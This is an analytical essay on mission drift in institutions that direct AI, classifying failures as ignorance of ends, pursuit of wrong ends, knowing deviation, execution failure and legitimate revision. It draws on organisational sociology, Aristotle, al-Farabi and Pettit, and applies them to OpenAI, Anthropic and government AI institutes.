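# How institutions that direct AI drift from their stated ends: a classification of failures

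## What it means for an organisation to have an end and to lose it

Mission drift is a lasting gap between an organisation's publicly stated purpose and its conduct. Sociologists and management scholars have studied it in charities, hospitals, public agencies and lenders to the poor. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because some of the companies that train the most capable models, and the public bodies that test those models, say they serve public purposes such as benefiting humanity or informing governments about danger. Outsiders rely on these statements when they decide how far to trust the people in charge.

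An organisation acquires a purpose when people write one down and others act on it. The founders of a company or charity can state its purpose in the charter or certificate of incorporation they file with the state. A public body gets its purpose from a founding law or a minister's direction. Most organisations add a mission statement, a sentence or two for staff and the public. *Anchors Aweigh*, by Grimes, Williams and Zhao, describes a mission as a bridge between what an organisation takes itself to be and what it does. The mission specifies why the organisation should exist and how it should act, and so directs its members' attention. Publishing it also creates expectations among customers, donors and regulators, who judge the organisation's later conduct against them.

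The certificate of incorporation legally binds a company's directors, but a motto has no legal force. Google displayed "Don't Be Evil" prominently in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words had no legal effect, according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026).

### Official and operative goals

In 1961 the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished an organisation's official goals, the general aims stated in charters, annual reports and executives' speeches, from its operative goals, the ends that its actual operating policies serve. He argued that understanding an organisation requires looking past the official goals. His main example was the voluntary general hospital. At different stages, a hospital's most pressing task might be to raise capital, win public acceptance, secure medical skill or coordinate a growing staff. Whichever group handled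 that task, whether trustees, doctors or administrators, tended to gain power, and the operative goals moved towards that group's priorities, while the official goal, care of the sick, could stay the same.

Official goals survive such shifts because they commit the people who set them to so little. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, quotes Perrow's remark that they are "purposely vague and general" and gives the example "All Americans are entitled to health care." Hardly anyone objects to that, but an operative version would specify where the money comes from and which other goals lose out, and at that point supporters start to leave. The vagueness lets people with different priorities support the same goal. Management teaching still includes this point. OpenStax's textbook chapter *17.4 Goals or Outcome Statements* describes official goals as usually ambiguous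 and aimed at acceptance. The notes for UNC's course *SOCI110 Module 2* describe them as a way to secure legitimacy, while operative goals direct employees and supply the criteria of performance.

An organisation's stated end is the purpose it publicly says it exists to serve. Its operative end is the purpose its spending, hiring and decisions actually serve. Some gap between the two is unavoidable, because a vague stated end allows many courses of action and somebody has to choose one. Drift begins when those choices no longer serve the stated end and nobody corrects them.

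Grimes and colleagues define drift differently, as a discontinuity that outside audiences perceive between an organisation's actions and its image. This definition suits the study of reputation, but it works less well for organisations such as AI companies, where outsiders cannot see most of the conduct, because a divergence that no outsider has noticed would not count. They also object to treating drift as a plain failure of management, a habit that comes largely from writing on social enterprises such as microfinance, where Muhammad Yunus accused several lenders of turning from the poor towards profit. They are right that an organisation that never departs from its past pattern may fail to adapt to a changed world. But that argument only supports changing the purpose openly, and does not justify advertising a purpose the organisation has stopped serving.

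### A charity that outlived its purpose

The National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis, later the March of Dimes, had an unusually definite end, which was to help combat polio. President Franklin D. Roosevelt, a polio survivor, and his law partner Basil O'Connor established it in 1938, and citizens' donations paid for it (Mawdsley, 2016). Thousands of volunteers joined. The foundation funded the research behind Jonas Salk's vaccine, and on 12 April 1955 O'Connor announced that the vaccine worked.

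An organisation that has achieved its end has to decide what to do next. David Sills, a researcher at Columbia University, examined the charity and its volunteers in the 1957 book *The Volunteers*. e-Volunteerism's *Volunteers, the March of Dimes, and the Fight Against Polio* finds the issues still pertinent: the volunteers' energy and devotion remained after the job they had been recruited for was done. O'Connor at first said publicly that mental health was the greatest single problem facing Americans and that the foundation was considering it, but the foundation then chose arthritis and birth defects. The health campaigner Mary Lasker, who had urged O'Connor to take up mental health, called this a great shame in an oral history at Columbia University and said she did not know what had changed his mind.

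Lasker was a disappointed advocate, so the regret is not evidence that the foundation chose badly. It is more instructive that the foundation already existed when it went looking for a new purpose, and that nothing in the fight against polio pointed to arthritis over mental illness. Even deciding that the job was done required judgement. Mawdsley describes a period when an effective vaccine was available but few teenagers were seeking it, so a strict reader of the founding purpose could have argued that the work was not finished until the population was vaccinated.

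Still, this looks more like legitimate revision than drift. Legitimate revision is an open change of ends or commitments, for stated reasons, by those entitled to make it, and is not in itself a failure. The foundation's leaders had the authority to choose a new cause, and donors who disliked it could stop giving. The case fits the definition less well on stated reasons, since the reasons for the change remained obscure, at least to Lasker.

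### AI developers: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI, the AI developer that makes ChatGPT, states on its *About* page that its mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". It defines artificial general intelligence as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It adds that it will also consider the mission fulfilled if its work helps others achieve this outcome, so it could reach its stated end without building the technology first, or at all. This wording is a revision. OpenAI writes in *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission* that it "rephrased" its mission after 2015.

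OpenAI began as a nonprofit. A nonprofit may earn more than it spends, but it must use the surplus for its purposes and cannot pay it out to founders or investors. This protects its stated end, because it has no shareholders who would profit from abandoning it. It also makes large sums hard to raise, so OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to pay for its research. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, under the arrangement of October 2025 the nonprofit is the OpenAI Foundation and the business is OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation. The two have the same mission, and the Foundation holds 26 per cent of the Group's shares, appoints all the Group's directors and can replace them at any time.

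A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, used the sale of Twitter to explain to ABC News how this differs from an ordinary corporation. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Elon Musk the wrong person to run a public forum, refusing his offer would have breached their duty to shareholders because it was so far above their advisers' valuation. Directors of a public benefit corporation could also have considered the sale's effect on the forum.

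Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Its stated public benefit is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term good. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in order to sell shares to the public, lists three things the company has to balance: stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people its conduct materially affects, and the public benefit itself. Elsewhere Anthropic describes its mission more briefly as "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI". This mission overlaps with the stated public benefit but is not equivalent to it, since a transition could be safe and still leave most people with little benefit.

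The duty to balance is weaker than it may sound, because the law asks directors only to weigh the public benefit against other interests and leaves the weights to them. Anthropic nonetheless calls its mission "the final arbiter in our decisions" in *Making AI systems you can rely on*. The company partly concedes the weakness in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, which explains that the legal form gives directors latitude to consider the public but was not enough for the challenges the company foresaw. It therefore set up a trust with power over the board. Anthropic also faces less outside scrutiny than a nonprofit. Willison (2026) points out that it has no duty to file public documents with the US tax authority every year, as nonprofits do. Observers have used these filings to follow OpenAI's mission statement over time. Humanity's benefit is also much harder to measure than profit. Sarah Kreps,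 who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told ABC News that the real test comes when the public benefit "becomes costly".

Developers have tried to make their ends more definite. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) breaks the company's charter into five aims, including that safe practice becomes universal and is backed by law, and that democracies hold the lead in AI. This moves from official towards operative goals. As Kerr would predict, many people who endorse the benefit of humanity would dispute the aim about democracies. The five aims can also conflict, for instance if keeping a lead leaves less time for safety work.

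A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Anthropic released the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023 and had reached version 3.3 by May 2026. Under such a framework, the developer defines a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving substantial help to someone building a chemical or biological weapon, and tests its models for it. If a model has that capability, the developer has to tighten its safeguards, for example by adding software that screens users' requests and the model's answers, or by restricting which employees can access the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

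Observers can check a company's conduct against the specific commitments in a framework in a way they can't against a mission statement. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month interval in its policy had run out, and it lengthened the interval to six months. A mission to benefit humanity sets no deadline against which to measure such a lapse. But a framework is still a means to the stated end, and a company can comply with it fully and fail to serve that end if the framework requires too little.

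### Governance bodies: the British and American institutes

A governance body is a public institution that tests, regulates or sets standards for AI. The mission of the UK's AI Security Institute, which is part of the Cabinet Office, is to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The institute says on its *About* page that it informs governments "so they can keep the public safe". Its immediate end is to inform governments, and whether anyone is safer depends on what ministers do with the information.

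The American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Department of Commerce. The government has renamed it more than once. In May 2026 it was still the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but its official NIST page is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. NIST describes the centre as "industry's primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing and joint research aimed at "harnessing and securing the potential" of commercial systems.

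The British institute's remit is to study risks for governments, while the American centre's is to serve as a contact for industry and to consider the technology's promise as well as its security. Close attention to companies' wishes might therefore be a sign of drift at the British institute but part of the job at the American centre. A critic may think the American remit is a poor one, but that is an objection to the end itself. Drift is a departure from the end an institution has, so identifying it requires first reading what that end is.

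### Why drift matters more when decisions are hard to reverse

Most organisations that drift from their ends can recover. When a charity drifts, for example, donors notice, income falls and a new director takes over, and the loss is the good the charity failed to do in the meantime. Recovery requires that somebody finds out about the drift and that the damage can still be repaired.

AI puts the second requirement in doubt. A company can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, and the developer cannot recall them all if it later changes its mind. Anthropic says its first aim is for powerful AI to come into use without "severe, irreversible harms". In its share filing, quoted by ABC News, it expects AI to exert "tremendous and potentially decisive influence" over human undertakings. If that forecast is right,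 a developer's operative end over a few years could have effects that no later reform of the company would undo.

The forecast comes from a business that was about to sell shares, and a reader who expects AI to spread slowly, with time to correct mistakes, will see less at stake. But even a modest chance of permanent harm makes late discovery dangerous, because people who wait for drift to show in its results may find it only after the harm is done. Public bodies face the same problem of timing. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under which the American centre evaluates models before release. Developers can delay or change a model in response to a finding at that stage, but once the weights are public, a finding can only serve as a warning.

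An organisation can lose its end in three ways. In ignorance of ends, it does not know what its end requires, or does not know that its conduct departs from that end. In the pursuit of wrong ends, it sincerely works for something other than its stated end, such as a measure, a means or a funder's aim. In knowing deviation, those who decide know what the end requires and act otherwise. A skipped safety test could come from any of the three, and telling them apart requires evidence of what the people in charge knew and what they were trying to do.

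## Three failures and how to tell them apart

Suppose an AI developer has promised to test every new model for its ability to help someone build a chemical weapon, then releases one without running the test. An investigator can ask three questions about the people who approved the release. Did they know what the company's stated end required? Were they working for that end? If so, did they act on it?

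If the directors did not know, perhaps because nobody told them that the model was good at chemistry or because they believed the test had taken place, the failure is ignorance of ends. If they knew about the promise but were sincerely working for something else, such as a high place in a public ranking of models, the failure is the pursuit of wrong ends. If they knew that safety required the test and regarded safety as the company's purpose, but went ahead because a competitor was about to launch, the failure is knowing deviation.

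The question about knowledge comes first because nobody can knowingly break a requirement they have never heard of. An investigator who starts with motives may accuse confused people of bad faith.

The word "sincerely" matters too, because it separates pursuing a wrong end from knowing deviation. Executives who privately gave up on the mission years ago, but keep it on the website because it helps with recruitment, are also working for another end. Their case is knowing deviation because they know what the stated end requires and act otherwise. People pursue a wrong end when they believe that the substitute end is what the organisation is for, or that serving it amounts to serving the stated end.

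The answers can differ between people and change over time. An engineer may know something the directors don't. Managers may knowingly drop a test, and their successors may then leave it out because they have never heard of it. The questions therefore apply to the people with authority to decide, at the time they decide.

### Aristotle and al-Farabi

Philosophers drew these distinctions for individuals long before anyone applied them to companies. In Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that ignorance of the particular circumstances usually excuses a bad act. His examples include a man who sets off a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and someone who gives another person a drink to save him but kills him. Aristotle does not excuse ignorance of what one ought to aim at, because he thinks this ignorance is how people become bad.

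Even ignorance of circumstances is no excuse if it is the agent's own fault. Aristotle mentions double penalties for offences committed while drunk, since the offender could have stayed sober, and punishment for people who are ignorant through carelessness. By this standard, a board that failed to receive a test result through no fault of its own has an excuse, but a board that arranged not to receive it does not.

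Book VII of the *Nicomachean Ethics* distinguishes the incontinent person, in the usual translation, from the self-indulgent one. The incontinent person judges that an act is bad but does it anyway out of appetite or anger, which philosophers still call *akrasia*, or weakness of will. The self-indulgent person pursues the same pleasures by choice, thinking it right to do so. Their actions look alike, so Aristotle tells them apart by what they think afterwards. The incontinent person tends to repent, while the self-indulgent person stands by the choice, because "vice is unconscious of itself".

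Aristotle compares the incontinent person to a city that has good laws but does not use them, and the wicked person to a city that uses its laws but has wicked ones. An AI developer whose managers ignore its sound safety policy is like the first city. A developer whose staff carefully follow a policy written to suit the sales department is closer to the second.

Socrates held that nobody acts against what they judge best, so every apparent case of weakness of will is really one of ignorance. If that were true of organisations, none would knowingly deviate from its ends, and better information would cure every kind of drift. Aristotle answers that this view contradicts the observed facts, but he concedes a good deal to it. He distinguishes having knowledge from using it. Someone can accept that a certain kind of food is good for everyone and fail to register that the food on the table is of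 that kind. People in the grip of passion can also recite the right rule without meaning it, as drunks can recite Empedocles and beginners can string together the phrases of a science they have yet to absorb. Staff can quote a mission statement in the same way, without anyone asking whether it applies to the product under discussion, so quoting it is weak evidence that they are using it.

The tenth-century philosopher al-Farabi applied a similar distinction to whole communities. He knew Aristotle's *Ethics* intimately, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *al-Farabi's Philosophy of Society and Religion*. He thought a political community exists to lead its members to happiness, which he identified with the perfection of reason. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *FĀRĀBĪ vi. Political Philosophy* describes three ways he thought a regime could fail. Citizens of ignorant regimes have never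 had the chance to learn what happiness is. Citizens of erring regimes hold false opinions about it. Citizens of wicked regimes hold the same views as virtuous citizens, but their desires lead them to pursue other ends.

Al-Farabi's classification of failed regimes is the closest precedent for the three failures of organisations, but the fit is imperfect. His ignorant citizens never knew the true end, whereas an organisation that is ignorant of its end has usually written it down. In his scheme, all three kinds of failed regime end up pursuing the same lower ends, such as wealth, honour and domination, so an investigator who sees only the pursuit of wealth cannot tell which kind of failure produced it.

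### Two senses of "wrong end"

According to Encyclopaedia Iranica, al-Farabi thought a regime could end up in error in two ways. Its founder might have been deluded or dishonest about receiving revelation, so that the regime was wrong from the start, or a virtuous regime might have changed as false views and practices entered it. *Introducing Al-Farabi's Political Philosophy to Modern Politics* (Azzuhri, 2022) lists a "diverted" city as a separate type from the erring one.

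The phrase "wrong end" has the same ambiguity, since an organisation may have departed from its stated end or its stated end may have been bad all along. A tobacco company founded to sell cigarettes is an example of the second case, because it is still doing what it was set up to do.

A critic who says an organisation has departed from its stated end can show this by comparing its conduct with a text, while a critic who says the end itself is bad needs a moral or political case against it. Someone who thinks no company should try to build artificial general intelligence would object to OpenAI's stated end even if OpenAI served it perfectly. When the stated end is vague, a critic who alleges a departure has a stronger case if they rely on a more specific reading that the organisation itself has published, such as Anthropic's five aims.

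Faithfulness to a stated end is not always good, either. Aristotle reports a sophists' puzzle about a fool who believes that good acts are bad but is too weak-willed to act on that belief. The fool therefore does good, so folly combined with weakness of will seems to be a virtue. Outsiders may likewise be glad when an organisation with a harmful purpose drifts from it through poor discipline.

### Legitimate revision

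Aristotle also recognized legitimate revision. His example is Neoptolemus in Sophocles' *Philoctetes*, who resolves to tell a lie at Odysseus's urging and then finds that he cannot go through with it. Aristotle thinks Neoptolemus deserves praise for abandoning the resolution. Aristotle contrasts the self-controlled person, who resists appetite but will listen to argument, with the stubborn person, who resists argument and enjoys not being persuaded. A board that keeps a safety test after learning that the test no longer detects danger is being stubborn rather than self-controlled.

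But people can also change their minds too easily. The philosopher Richard Holton has argued that weakness of will, as people ordinarily understand it, means giving up a resolution too readily rather than acting against one's best judgement. Experiments on how people use the term did not fully support this. In *What in the world is weakness of will?*, Holton and a co-author conclude that the ordinary notion is a cluster of features with no single definition. Radoilska (2012), in *Akrasia and Ordinary Weakness of Will*, argues that acting against one's own judgement is the central failure, and that what Holton describes is an unsuccessful attempt to deal with it. A company would fit Radoilska's description if it could not bring itself to keep a commitment and so rewrote it to match its conduct.

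Whichever of them is right about the concept, Holton's idea exposes a weakness in the definition of legitimate revision. An organisation can change a commitment openly, with reasons, through the proper people, and still change it too readily. A commitment is meant to hold when keeping it becomes difficult. It is therefore useful to check whether the organisation could have foreseen the reason for the change when it made the commitment. A developer that promises to pause if its models become too dangerous can foresee that competitors may carry on, so that is a poor reason to withdraw the promise. Discovering that a test measures the wrong thing is a better reason to replace it. Anthropic's decision to drop its pause commitment is a hard case for this check. It can also be unclear who is entitled to make a change, as the disputes over OpenAI's restructuring showed.

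A revision applies to what an organisation does afterwards and does not excuse an earlier breach. Anthropic's late round of tests must therefore be assessed separately from the longer interval it later adopted.

### Failures of execution

The late tests look like a plain failure of execution, in which people know the end, work for it and fall short. Hernandez Flowerman (2024), in *Weakness of Political Will*, which uses American inaction on climate change as its main example, adapts the philosopher Amélie Rorty's account of individuals to governments and other political bodies. She finds four points at which the process leading from a body's aims to its actions can break down:

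- A failure of commitment occurs when a body does not commit itself to its own founding aims, because it misunderstands them or is too divided to act.
- A failure of rationality occurs when it misjudges its situation or reasons badly about its options.
- True akrasia occurs when it judges that it ought to do something and decides otherwise.
- A failure to follow through occurs when it decides to act and does not bring the action about.

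Hernandez Flowerman counts all four as weakness of will. When judging drift, it makes sense to set aside failures to follow through where the people in charge tried but lacked the means. The line could follow Pettit, who in *Akrasia, collective and individual* calls an agent akratic only if acting as required was feasible and nothing in the agent's constitution or circumstances had malfunctioned. A public institute that cannot hire enough chemists to run its tests has failed in execution. If its director learns that the tests are not happening, has money to fix the problem and spends it on something else, the failure becomes knowing deviation.

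Companies often cite competitive pressure as an excuse. Pettit does exclude agents under "mesmerising external forces of intimidation or temptation" from responsibility, but competition is a normal condition of business and rarely that strong. Aristotle's discussion in Book III of a captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm is more useful. The captain would never do this in calm weather but still chooses to do it, and Aristotle regards such acts as closer to voluntary than involuntary. Whether they deserve blame depends on what the agent gave up and what was gained. He also finds it absurd to take credit for one's noble acts while blaming outside attractions for the base ones, as a developer does when it attributes its safety research to its values and its skipped tests to the market.

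Deadlock is harder to place in the three-part classification. In one of Hernandez Flowerman's examples, lawmakers agree that a government should secure equal representation, but one faction wants to expand voting rights, the other wants stricter rules against fraud, and the government does nothing. Neither faction has acted against its own judgement or replaced the end with a different one. The closest category is ignorance of ends, because the lawmakers as a group have not settled what equal representation requires, although each faction feels certain that it knows.

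Hernandez Flowerman's account of failures of rationality also suggests how one failure can turn into another. People who cannot have something often come to value it less, which is called adaptive preference. Managers who give up strong safeguards as unattainable may at first regret it. If they later persuade themselves that the safeguards were never worth having, they have moved from knowing deviation to sincerely pursuing a wrong end.

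### What evidence would show

Internal documents are the best evidence of what the people in charge knew, and budgets are the best evidence of what they were working for. When two cases otherwise look the same, it helps to compare how those people reacted when someone pointed out the gap between the institution's stated ends and its actions.

| | Internal documents | Budgets | Reaction to being told |
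|---|---|---|---|
| **Ignorance of ends** | No discussion of what the end requires, or warnings that never reached the people in charge | Money goes to work that staff believe serves the end | Surprise, then correction |
| **Pursuit of wrong ends** | Plans and reviews that treat a measure, a means or a funder's aim as success | Money follows the substitute | Denial that anything is wrong, and a defence of the substitute |
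| **Knowing deviation** | Warnings that reached the people in charge, with reasons for overriding them | Less money than their own estimates called for | No surprise; excuses, concealment or regret |
| **Failure of execution** | Decisions to act, followed by reports of obstacles | Funds allocated but unspent, or too small for the job | Agreement, and a new plan |
| **Legitimate revision** | A public notice with reasons, from people entitled to decide | Spending shifts after the notice | Reference to the published reasons |

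The column on reactions follows Aristotle, who used repentance as a test for ignorance as well as for incontinence. In his account, someone who does harm through ignorance and is pained to find out acted involuntarily. Someone who finds out and feels no regret did not act voluntarily either, but Aristotle thinks this person is different enough to need a separate name. Similarly, an executive who learns that the safety tests never took place and shows no regret may have been ignorant, but outsiders now have reason to doubt that safety was the executive's end at all.

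People can fake surprise and regret, and companies hire professionals to help, so costly corrections, such as delaying a release or withdrawing a product, are better evidence than apologies. Denial is also ambiguous, because people who sincerely pursue a wrong end and people who are lying will both deny that there is a problem. Private messages can distinguish the two, although executives who expect a lawsuit write less down. Budgets are harder to fake, but they are easy to misread because testing a model may cost far less than training it. A small share of spending on testing doesn't by itself prove neglect.

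Outsiders seldom see internal documents unless a court, an inquiry or a leak makes them public, so they can often show that an AI developer's conduct departs from its stated end well before they can say which failure caused it.

### Can an organisation know anything?

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* that some groups are agents in their own right, though a sceptic might say that only people know things and that "the board knew" is a loose way of describing what its members knew. Hernandez Flowerman agrees with List and Pettit, and gives two marks of such a group. It persists when its members change, as the US Supreme Court has done through the replacement of every justice, and it has a decision procedure whose results may not match any member's judgement. A board of directors has both marks, unlike a crowd at a bus stop, which has neither.

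Pettit illustrates the gap between a group and its members with a company whose employees must decide whether to give up a pay rise to fund a safety measure. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the measure would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each of three employees thinks a different condition is not met, so all three oppose the sacrifice. But each condition still has two votes in favour, so if a chairperson takes a vote on each condition and follows the results, the group accepts a sacrifice that every member opposes.

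The board of an AI developer could face a similar problem. Suppose three directors agree to pause work on a model only if it crosses a danger threshold and the company's safeguards are inadequate.

| | The model crosses the danger threshold | Safeguards are inadequate | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Director A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Director B** | Yes | No | No |
| **Director C** | No | Yes | No |
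| **Board, by majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each director's views are consistent. B thinks the model is dangerous but well protected, and C thinks it is poorly protected but does not need protection. But the board as a whole has affirmed both conditions for a pause and rejected the pause.

This can happen because different majorities support the two conditions. Two of the three directors accept each condition, so at least one director accepts both, but one director is not a majority. With three conditions, each rejected by a different person, there can be nobody who accepts them all, as in Pettit's example.

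The board can avoid the contradiction by voting on only one of the two questions. If it votes on the conditions and lets the results decide, it pauses. If it votes only on the pause, work continues. Pettit argues that a group can be responsive to its members' individual views or be collectively rational, but cannot guarantee both. In *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (2003), he argues that this dilemma arises for any group that avows purposes, and that such groups have to impose reason at the level of the group. AI developers with missions and safety frameworks are groups of this kind.

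Either way of voting has a drawback. If the votes on the conditions decide, Director B can block a pause by voting that the model does not cross the threshold, while believing that it does. The minutes would then record the model as below the threshold, although two of the three directors believe otherwise. If the board votes only on the pause, nobody can check its reasoning later. Whoever sets the agenda may be able to choose the outcome by choosing what goes to a vote.

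Only Director A believed that a pause was due, and A voted for one. B and C also followed their own judgement, so no director knowingly deviated from the board's end, though an outsider reading the minutes would probably suspect it. The board might still count as akratic in Pettit's broad sense, since its own judgements called for an action that it could have taken but did not. Pettit describes akrasia as "a sort of constitutional disorder", in which an agent fails to achieve the unity it lays claim to.

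It is therefore better to treat the vote, on its own, as closer to ignorance of ends. The board has not noticed that its findings and its rule together require a pause. If the company secretary then points this out, the directors can reopen one of the findings, pause, or openly change the rule. If they leave the findings and the rule in place and carry on, they are deviating knowingly.

Hernandez Flowerman thinks List and Pettit's account is too narrow, because they trace group akrasia to conflicts between members acting for the group and members acting for themselves. She argues that a group's own process can also break down, for instance between a judgement and the decision that should follow from it. An investigator therefore needs to examine how the organisation reached its decision, including who set the agenda and who received which reports, as well as what individuals wanted.

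### A rival typology

Management researchers classify drift by other features. Grimes and colleagues define drift as a discontinuity that outsiders perceive. They classify it by whether the organisation's leaders coordinated it, and by whether it affected the core of the business, such as its main customers and what it offers them, or only the periphery, such as its suppliers and administration.

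On one account, inconsistent behaviour comes from conflicts of values inside and around an organisation. Leaders who pay close attention to these conflicts tend to coordinate their organisation's response, while those who do not leave their staff to respond separately. At General Motors, managers of different car brands pushed the limits of their own policies until some Chevrolets cost more than models from Cadillac, the company's premium brand. Outsiders tend to forgive coordinated departures because these look like deliberate extensions of what the organisation already does. For example, Google moved into robotics and biotechnology while its stated mission was still to organise the world's information, and outsiders saw this as growth.

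Grimes and colleagues also expect changes to the core to look more responsive than changes at the edges. Liz Claiborne, a maker of formal clothes for professional women, made only piecemeal changes when offices began to allow casual dress, and its performance declined. Drift can therefore be a useful adaptation, though Grimes cautions in Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drifting effectively* (2019) that the study "does not advocate mission drift for its own sake".

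Their most distinctive prediction is that departures from the core are most likely when leaders have either very little freedom over resources or a great deal, a U-shaped relationship. Leaders with little to spare depend on outsiders and adjust their work to suit whoever pays. Those with plenty can indulge in pet projects and undisciplined experiments. America Online's high share price, for example, let its chief executive try to remake the company by buying Time Warner for $165 billion. Organisations between these extremes have enough to be independent but not enough to waste, so they concentrate on their main work.

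Grimes and colleagues support this theoretical proposition with earlier research and examples but do not test it on data. Applying it to AI developers also requires care, because it depends on how resources compare with needs. A company with billions in the bank may still depend on investors if training its next model will cost more than it has. It could then face pressure from funders while still having money for expensive diversions.

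Varendh-Mansson, Wry and Szafarz (2020), in *Anchors Aweigh? Then Time to Head Upstream*, reply that the theory assumes a single clear mission, although most organisations pursue several goals. They distinguish organisations with a single mission from those that separate their missions into different units and those that integrate them. When missions are separated, one audience may see a change as faithful to the mission while another sees it as drift. When missions are integrated, it is unclear what to measure drift against. For example, a nanotechnology start-up that does more scientific research may be neglecting its products or investing in better ones.

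Conflicting values may also protect an organisation with several missions. Grimes and colleagues treat them as a cause of inconsistent behaviour, but Varendh-Mansson and colleagues argue that groups with different values can stop any one goal from taking over. This argument is strong for public benefit corporations, because if everyone with influence over such a company cares mainly about profit, nobody will defend the public benefit.

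Their other main objection is that Grimes and colleagues blur the line between drift and strategy by counting intended change as drift. Earlier researchers had treated drift as slow and unintended, something people often recognise only in retrospect. Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also doubt that audiences forgive deliberate departures, and cite research suggesting that people punish clear, intentional violations more harshly than accidental ones. They add that changes to an organisation's core raise its risk of failure.

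Drift should not be another name for strategy, but intention is a poor test for separating them. Executives who secretly abandon a safety commitment also act intentionally, and their company has still left its stated end. A better test is whether the institution changed its end openly. Google's case is hard to classify by either test, because the company moved into new fields in public, but Larry Page did not say that it had outgrown its mission statement until fourteen years after its launch.

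The typology of Grimes and colleagues covers things that questions about knowledge and motive leave out, such as how audiences react, how deeply a departure affects the business and how resources make one more likely. Their debate with Varendh-Mansson and colleagues also shows that it may be wrong to judge an organisation with several ends by a single stated end. The three-part classification covers drift that outsiders have missed, and it separates cases that look alike from outside but need different remedies. Better reporting may be enough for a board that never learned of a skipped test, but it will do little for one that knew about the test and skipped it anyway.

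## Ignorance of ends: when an organisation does not know what its purpose requires

People can work sincerely for an organisation's purpose and still not know what it requires of them. The purpose may be too vague to settle a practical question, or the people who see that something is wrong may not be the people who decide. Sometimes so many people have handled the work that nobody can say what it was for. AI developers are exposed to all of these problems. OpenAI's account of an accident in July 2026 shows, almost day by day, how staff noticed a danger weeks before their leaders understood it.

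### Ends too vague to guide a choice

In 1968 the sociologists Keith Warner and Eugene Havens asked why so many organisations neglect the goals they claim in favour of goals that keep the organisation going. Part of their answer was that many claimed goals are intangible. Nobody can say precisely what reaching them would look like, so nobody can show that a given programme helps. A hospital that wants to cut deaths from heart attacks can count deaths, but a church that wants to deepen its members' faith can start a youth club and still not know, ten years later, whether the club helped.

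In a 1956 study of adult education in Los Angeles, Burton Clark described what happens to an organisation that does not know what its purpose requires. The city's adult schools had a broad duty to educate adults but no agreed view of what adults should learn. Their administrators had low standing in a school system built for children. State funding depended on attendance, and adults, unlike children, did not have to attend. Administrators therefore opened classes that attracted many students and closed those that didn't. When critics complained that some popular classes were hardly education, neither side had an agreed standard for settling the question.

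Clark called the values of such an organisation precarious. He thought this happens when nobody has defined the values, when the people who serve them lack full legitimacy, or when the surrounding population does not accept them. A school for adults that teaches what adults want may be doing its job, but nobody in Los Angeles could know whether it was.

People criticise mission statements for being too broad and for being too vague, two complaints that are easy to confuse. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines a goal as a desired state of the world or a set of such states. A broad goal is then a large set. "Relieve hardship" covers thousands of outcomes, so a charity can choose among them, but it can still tell that it has failed if nobody is better off. A vague goal is a set with unclear boundaries, so people who agree on all the facts may still disagree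 about whether an outcome belongs in it. The paper accepts that real goals are often vague, and defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. An organisation with a very vague end could therefore fully command its staff and budget and still lack control in this sense, because it cannot tell whether it is achieving anything.

OpenAI's mission is broad and vague, since it does not specify what counts as a benefit to all of humanity or who judges this. Suppose a new model would speed up medical research but put most translators out of work. People who fully accept the mission could still disagree about whether to release it.

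The nearest thing to a working definition is the OpenAI Charter (2018), which promises that OpenAI will stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shares OpenAI's values, takes safety seriously and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign for nonprofit control of OpenAI, says that the company's 2025 restructuring agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to adopt the Charter. The campaign wants OpenAI to confirm that the promise still holds and to explain how it has prepared to keep it. Until somebody decides which rivals share OpenAI's values and how close a rival must be to building artificial general intelligence, the directors could break the promise without realising it.

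The phrase "safety and security" has more immediate consequences. Under the same agreements, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. On other matters they may balance the two, so much depends on how the company classifies its decisions. Suppose a team wants to restart a risky test soon after a security fault. Directors may weigh the cost of delay to investors if this is a question of research scheduling, but not if it is a safety decision. Not For Private Gain noted that, as of September 2026, OpenAI had not publicly described how it interprets the scope of the phrase.

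The company may, however, know what the rule covers even though outsiders do not. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release under a contract that may contain a good definition, and the campaign points out that OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing the relevant wording. If the directors have a definition and apply it, the problem is secrecy. They are ignorant of their end only if they have never worked out which decisions the rule covers.

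There is also a case for leaving ends vague, since a precise account of humanity's benefit written when OpenAI began in 2015 would probably look odd now. But an organisation can keep a general purpose and still decide who interprets it and record the interpretations. Courts do this with phrases such as "due process", which have a definite meaning today because judges have applied them to thousands of cases. A developer could keep a similar record of its hard decisions, so that a new director could find out what the mission had required in the past. Organisations still need to do this when their wording looks precise, as Anthropic found when its capability thresholds turned out to be ambiguous.

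### Knowledge that does not reach those who decide: the Challenger launch

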